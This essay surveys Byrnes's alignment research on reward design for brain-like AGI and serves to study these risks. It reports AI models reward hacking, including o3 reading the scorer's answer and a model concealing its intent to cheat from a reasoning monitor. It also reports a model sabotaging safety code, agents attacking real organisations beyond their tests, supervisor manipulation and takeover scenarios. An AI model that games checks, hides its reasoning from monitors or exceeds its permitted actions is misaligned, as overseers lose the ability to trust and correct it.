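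Flawed reward functions are common even in published research. The survey *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* applied eight simple checks to work on self-driving cars from leading venues and found flaws in almost all of it. According to *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, experts usually choose reward functions by trial and error. A reward for success alone often comes too rarely to learn from, so they replace it with more frequent rewards and adjust these as they go, which is reasonable when mistakes do little harm.

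The programmers of a brain-like AGI could try adding a penalty for lying. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes points out that this would be the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, because the program can only punish lies that it detects. If a lie gains the learner g, detection costs it c, and the chance of detection is p, lying pays whenever

p < g / c

If a lie gains the learner 1 and being caught carries a penalty of 100, the learner benefits on average from any lie with less than a 1 per cent chance of detection. A penalty of 10,000 lowers that threshold to 0.01 per cent, but a learner that keeps getting better at deception may eventually tell lies that are even less likely to be detected.

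A system can also learn a goal that differs from its reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end. A brain-like learner would soon correct that mistake, because running past the coin brings no reward and its critic would adjust. But the critic evaluates a plan before the reward function can respond to the results, so for some plans the correction comes too late. Byrnes thinks goal misgeneralisation matters mainly when an action can't be undone, or when the learner avoids the experience that would correct it.

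His clearest example, in *Reward Function Design* (2025), is a person who refuses to try an addictive drug because they foresee addiction, even though the drug would score highly on their brain's reward function. Some alcoholics even take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, to bring their rewards into line with their goals. This is sensible for an alcoholic, but an AI that did the equivalent could rewrite its own reward function to protect a goal its programmers never intended.

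### Learning after the test

A brain-like learner would keep learning after any test, so its motives could change along with its abilities. Suppose its critic gives a high value to the thought "my supervisor is satisfied". At first, the only way the system knows to satisfy its supervisor is to do good work, so it behaves well and passes the test. A month later it works out how to manipulate the supervisor, and the same value now gives it a motive to do so. Evaluators would have to repeat their tests whenever the system learned something important, and they might not notice when it had.

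Many safety researchers hope to use weaker, trusted AIs to supervise stronger, untrusted ones. Byrnes knows of no way to make even a weak brain-like AGI trustworthy, and he thinks LLMs aren't competent enough to help much. A supervisor would also have to learn the supervised system's new ideas, which could change the supervisor's own motives. His most practical objection is that checking only one decision in a thousand would save very little work. If an AI has spent six months working out a new company's strategy, a supervisor can't judge one of its decisions without learning most of what the AI learned in those months.

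This objection is strongest for decisions that require judgement. A supervisor doesn't need to understand a company's strategy to notice that an AI is copying itself to an outside server, and a fairly simple program could block the attempt. Such barriers would be most useful while the system was still too weak to get around them.

Byrnes also expects little from asking a brain-like AGI to solve alignment for its makers. If they reward it for plans they find convincing, it will produce convincing plans that may not work. Specialists already disagree about which plans would work, so some of them must find wrong plans convincing. If the makers instead reward it for long-run outcomes, it has a motive to take control of those outcomes. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes allows that an AGI might help with narrower questions, such as how future technology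 could affect its motives, but only after people had solved most of the problem themselves.

### What reinforcement learning has done to language models

Byrnes's account implies that LLMs should cheat more as developers train them harder on checkable tasks, and some studies from 2025 fit this. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 cheated in about 30 per cent of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks. In one attempt, o3 was asked to write a faster program, but it searched the scoring software for the correct answer and submitted that. METR asked o3 ten times whether the user wanted this kind of behaviour, and it answered no each time. On a broader set of tasks, where it usually had less information about the scoring, o3 cheated less than 1 per cent of the time.

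*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes something close to Byrnes's distinction between lying and getting caught. The researchers trained a model on programming tasks, and it wrote openly in its reasoning that it would trick the tests. They then penalised reasoning that showed an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, the model mostly stopped mentioning its intention but kept cheating.

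Cheating doesn't always increase from one model to the next. Anthropic said that its Claude 4 models, released in May 2025, were 65 per cent less likely than their predecessor to use loopholes in tasks susceptible to them. Byrnes's exchange rate is consistent with such improvements.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks. It then began to misbehave in other ways, and in 12 per cent of trials it tried to sabotage code for safety research. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this exercise, it still cheated, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The reward was the same in both cases, so the difference presumably came from what the model had learned from human text about people who cheat and people who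 follow the rules of a game. This supports Byrnes's claim that imitation shapes the motives of LLMs. A learner that had not been trained to imitate human text might not respond to such an instruction at all.

The incidents of 2026 were more serious because they affected real organisations. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skills. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that some 1,200 agents had shared more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them. Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into real systems during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached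 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

The UK's AI Security Institute compared two models more directly in a simulated network. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that an early version of GPT-6 Astra carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's filters against hacking were off for the Astra runs.

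This evidence does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Astra is also the more capable model, so it may complete more of the attacks it begins. Faulty test configurations can also make a model mistake a real target for a practice one. But the pattern fits Byrnes's account, in which selection for success weakens restraint. It also narrows the difference between LLMs and brain-like learners, because systems trained on an enormous amount of human text still attacked a company during a test. The incidents are weaker evidence for the hidden, long-term scheming he expects from brain-like AGI, since the Hugging Face agents' main aim, as far as METR could tell, was related to the test.

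In the discussion under *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, a reader doubted that anyone could say how quickly reinforcement learning dilutes the kindness LLMs get from earlier training. Byrnes agreed that he couldn't derive a limit, but thought experience now provided some evidence. The reader could imagine further training producing a ruthless agent with a few leftover human habits, or an eager, humanlike one with some ruthless instincts that it would reject on reflection. The incidents are compatible with both. Byrnes accepts in *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment* (2026) that mixtures are also possible, and he links different kinds of misalignment to different kinds of training.

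### Rewards modelled on human social instincts

In Byrnes's theory, the human brain is a reinforcement learner. Because some people are honest even when nobody is watching, he infers that at least one kind of reward function can produce that honesty, and he has spent years trying to work out what it is. His main idea is that the brain rewards thoughts as well as actions. For example, someone who realises an hour later that a puzzling remark was a compliment feels pleased, although nothing outside them has changed. Almost all reward functions in AI depend only on outward behaviour and its results, and Byrnes thinks a powerful learner trained with them will therefore learn to avoid getting caught.

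Byrnes proposes to adapt two human drives. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think a friend is happy and unpleasant to think a friend is suffering. Approval Reward applies when the friend's feelings are about oneself. In the example in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), a person talking to Zoe feels good if Zoe seems to feel good, and so comes to want her approval. People then get into the habit of imagining how they look to those they admire, which he thinks develops into pride in being honest, say. He would leave out the matching drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or pick fights, although he isn't certain sympathy would work properly without them.

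*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* considers several ways to build these drives. The version Byrnes currently leans towards goes roughly like this:

1. The learner watches many hours of video of people. To predict what they will do, it forms concepts of pleasure, distress and other emotions.
2. Programmers find the patterns of activity that represent these concepts and label them.
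3. Simple classifiers that recognise faces and voices help to detect when the learner is paying attention to a person.
4. At those moments the reward function checks the labelled patterns. It gives a positive reward if the learner believes the person is happy, and a negative one if it believes the person is suffering.
5. The learner also works with selected people, and receives a further reward when it believes that they approve of what it has done.

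In simplified form, the social part of the reward would be

r = aS + bA

where S is the happiness the learner attributes to people, A is the approval it believes it has from them, and a and b set the strength of each drive. If a is very large, the learner wants people to feel pleasure at any cost, and might strap everyone to a table with a heroin drip. Approval counteracts this, since people don't approve of someone who drugs them, but a learner that wants approval too much may flatter people or alter their brains to get it. Byrnes argues that sympathy does nothing if a is tiny and overwhelms everything else if a is huge, so some setting in between ought to be useful. He admits that this argument isn't airtight and that nobody knows what the setting is.

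The result may also depend on how the pride develops. Somebody can become a proud wine expert because his friends admire wine experts, or he can love wine first, come to admire others who love it, and then take pride in being one of them. Byrnes would rather an AI's pride grew from a desire, because he thinks a system that began with approval would learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest. His favourite plan, which he expects to fail, is to give the AI a strong dislike of confusion and hope that this grows into pride in finding out the truth and telling people about it. If it worked, the system would study the dangers of superintelligence and give people its advice whether they liked it or not.

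Even with the right settings, the learner might care about too few beings or too many. It could be as indifferent to people as people are to bacteria, or it could spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes also worries that human honesty may depend on at least a small chance of getting caught, which a superintelligence would not face. He now thinks some kinds of pride would persist even in a learner far more powerful than people, but only if they developed in the right way.

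Calculating the learner's reward from its thoughts could also distort those thoughts, as the OpenAI experiment suggests. A brain-like learner would be less vulnerable in one respect, because its world model would learn from prediction errors rather than reward, so reward would not directly distort its concepts of happiness and suffering. But the learner could still learn to avoid thinking about people who suffer, as humans often do.

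Neuroscientists would have to find the circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem that produce these drives, and explain how those circuits detect that a thought is about another person's feelings. Byrnes has proposed a mechanism, but he says it needs testing against maps of the brain's wiring and experiments. He guesses that the genome specifies compassion and norm-following in the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code. Programmers would also benefit from a detailed model of human emotions, which nobody has, and from an explanation of how a dislike of confusion turns into pride in honesty.

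### Choosing a goal the system already understands

Programmers might avoid some of these difficulties by letting the system learn about the world first and then choosing one of its concepts as its goal. Byrnes described such a plan in 2023 and called the result "mediocre alignment". The programmers would train the world model on video and text until it had a concept of human flourishing. They would then show it the phrase "human flourishing", record the pattern of activity in the network, and edit the critic to give a high value to thoughts that contained this pattern. The system should then prefer plans that it associates with human flourishing, and nobody would have to define flourishing in code.

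*Reward Function Design* includes a simple example with two concepts. A system rates each plan by how well it fits the ideas "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control". It could combine the ratings like this:

score = w × paperclips + (1 − w) × control

Suppose that a plan to seize every steel mill rates 0.9 for paperclips and 0.1 for human control, while a plan to run an ordinary factory rates 0.6 and 0.9. If w, the weight on paperclips, is 0.5, the factory plan scores 0.75 and the seizure plan 0.5. If w is 0.9, the seizure plan scores higher, at 0.82 to 0.63. The choice of concept matters as much as the weight. A system whose only goal was for people to end up in control could take over now and hand power back centuries later.

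Seth Herd developed the general approach in *Goals selected from learned knowledge* (2024). He suggested that developers pause training once a system understands the relevant concept but before it becomes dangerous, and then make that concept its goal. He thought this could also work for agents built from LLMs, whose developers can state goals in ordinary language.

The main weakness is that the pattern represents whatever the network has learned, which may be closer to "scenes that people describe as flourishing" than to flourishing itself. A powerful planner would also look for plans that activate the pattern as strongly as possible, and the strongest match might be something no person would want. If the programmers keep updating the critic with new labels, the system will eventually find situations where the labels are wrong, but if they stop, the concepts behind the chosen goal may change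 as the system learns more. Byrnes has found no satisfactory solution to this dilemma, which also affects his proposed social drives. In 2026 he had ideas for installing simple or concrete concepts as goals, but none for something as complicated as what people would want if they knew more.

This plan needs less knowledge of social instincts, but neuroscientists would have to explain how the striatum attaches value to an idea and what happens to that value when the idea changes. People still love their children after learning that children are made of atoms, so some human values survive a large change in understanding. Nobody knows which features of the brain make this possible, or whether they would be enough to keep a superintelligence's values stable.

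### Reasons to expect less ruthless systems

Human kindness is evidence that the problem has a solution, but Byrnes can't say how far that evidence applies to systems with much more power. In a dialogue in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, his optimistic character cites Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for thirty years and stayed fairly sane and humble. But Lee could not have overpowered everyone else on Earth, and many rulers have behaved much worse.

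In *The shard theory of human values* (2022), Quintin Pope and Alex Turner propose a theory of how values form that predicts less ruthless agents. They argue that reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it and does not by itself create a wish for reward. A baby who gets juice by reaching for a cup comes to want juice in similar situations. During childhood, this process produces many separate, interacting values. An AI that developed this way might come to value helping people, among other things, and then avoid experiences that would change that value, just as people avoid addictive drugs. The mechanism that worries Byrnes could therefore preserve good values as well as bad ones.

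Byrnes accepts that this can happen, but expects continual updates to bring a capable learner's goals ever closer to its reward function, including its loopholes. The disagreement depends partly on which values a learner acquires first. He thinks it would first learn to seem honest, because people's immediate reactions depend on how honest it seems. That is plausible, but he has no experiment with a brain-like learner to support it.

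*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues for a less demanding goal. An AI's motives could be quite alien, as long as they led it to behave safely in every dangerous situation it actually encountered. The essay acknowledges that an AI with long-term aims might still find a harmful course of action that its other principles happened to permit.

William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley suggest making AIs dislike risk, so that they would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on taking over the world. When a commenter recommended this proposal to Byrnes, he replied with an example in which somebody else may soon build a hostile superintelligence. An AI can rebel, with a 50 per cent chance of success, or give honest advice that prevents the catastrophe with probability X. If both kinds of failure are worth nothing to it, it prefers honest advice only when

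X × u(payment and safety) > 0.5 × u(ruling the universe)

where u is the value it puts on each outcome. Ruling the universe is worth at least as much to the AI as its payment, so X must exceed 50 per cent however much it dislikes risk. Byrnes doubts that people would follow good advice that reliably. The commenter disagreed, and expected such an AI to settle for a nearly certain reduction in the danger.

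### How Byrnes differs from Yudkowsky

Byrnes and Yudkowsky both expect disaster by default, but Byrnes is more optimistic that researchers can prevent it. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he attributes this difference to three disagreements with Yudkowsky.

| Question | Yudkowsky, as Byrnes reads him | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| How do an AI's motives arise? | As in humans: evolution shaped their drives, and the drives shaped their goals | Programmers write the drives themselves, which removes one step |
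| What will a superintelligence care about? | By default, only future outcomes | Future outcomes, but possibly also how it acts along the way |
| How exact must its values be? | Extremely exact | Less exact, if it can want to leave major decisions to people or to some fair process |

Removing a step helps only if programmers can predict what goals a reward function will produce, and Byrnes says nobody can do this yet for a brain-like AGI. A commenter objected that Yudkowsky had never claimed AIs would care only about outcomes, and Byrnes added a note accepting that he might have misread Yudkowsky.

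The same commenter raised a difficulty for AIs that care about how they act. An AI that objects only to murders it would commit itself might build a successor without that objection. An AI that wants more people to live, by contrast, will want its successors to share this aim. Byrnes replied that some preferences about the present would also pass to successors, such as a wish for people to stay in control at every moment. He was less sure about personal virtues, such as being a good friend.

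### Work that can start now

Byrnes wants researchers to study reward functions well before they need one, because he expects them to have very little time once a brain-like AGI works. He estimates that a typical 300-page reinforcement learning textbook has a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be, and the rest is about how to maximise it. He says neuroscientists who work on AI also neglect the subject and mostly study how the brain learns from reward.

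He next plans to reread the research on personality. If people differ partly because their innate drives differ in strength, these differences might show which drive strengths tend to make someone honest and which tend to make someone cruel. An article in Asterisk also says that some of the most relevant ideas for alignment will come from research on how the brain steers its own learning. Wiring maps that included the hypothalamus and brainstem would give both writers something to test.

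AI researchers can already test reward functions on small learners. DreamerV3 needs only one data-centre chip, so a university group could train it with rewards for what it represents internally as well as for what it does. The group could then let the agent keep learning and check whether its goal had changed. The group could also leave a loophole in the reward function and measure whether the agent exploited it only when this would go undetected. Success in a video game would not prove that a design was safe for AGI, but failure there would make the design a poor choice for a more capable agent.

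The incidents of 2026 suggest a more immediate need for secure test environments. Developers need networks that agents can't leave and monitors that don't rely on the agents' own reports of their actions. These precautions don't depend on how a system learns, so a group testing an early brain-like learner could use them too.

Byrnes asks people not to found companies to build brain-like AGI more safely. He thinks OpenAI and several other organisations began with similar intentions and made the situation worse by adding competitors. Most groups working towards brain-like AI dismiss the danger or believe they have an easy solution, so he wants to prepare a plan that even sceptical developers would be willing to follow. If no reward function can make such a system care about people, he would like researchers to establish that too.
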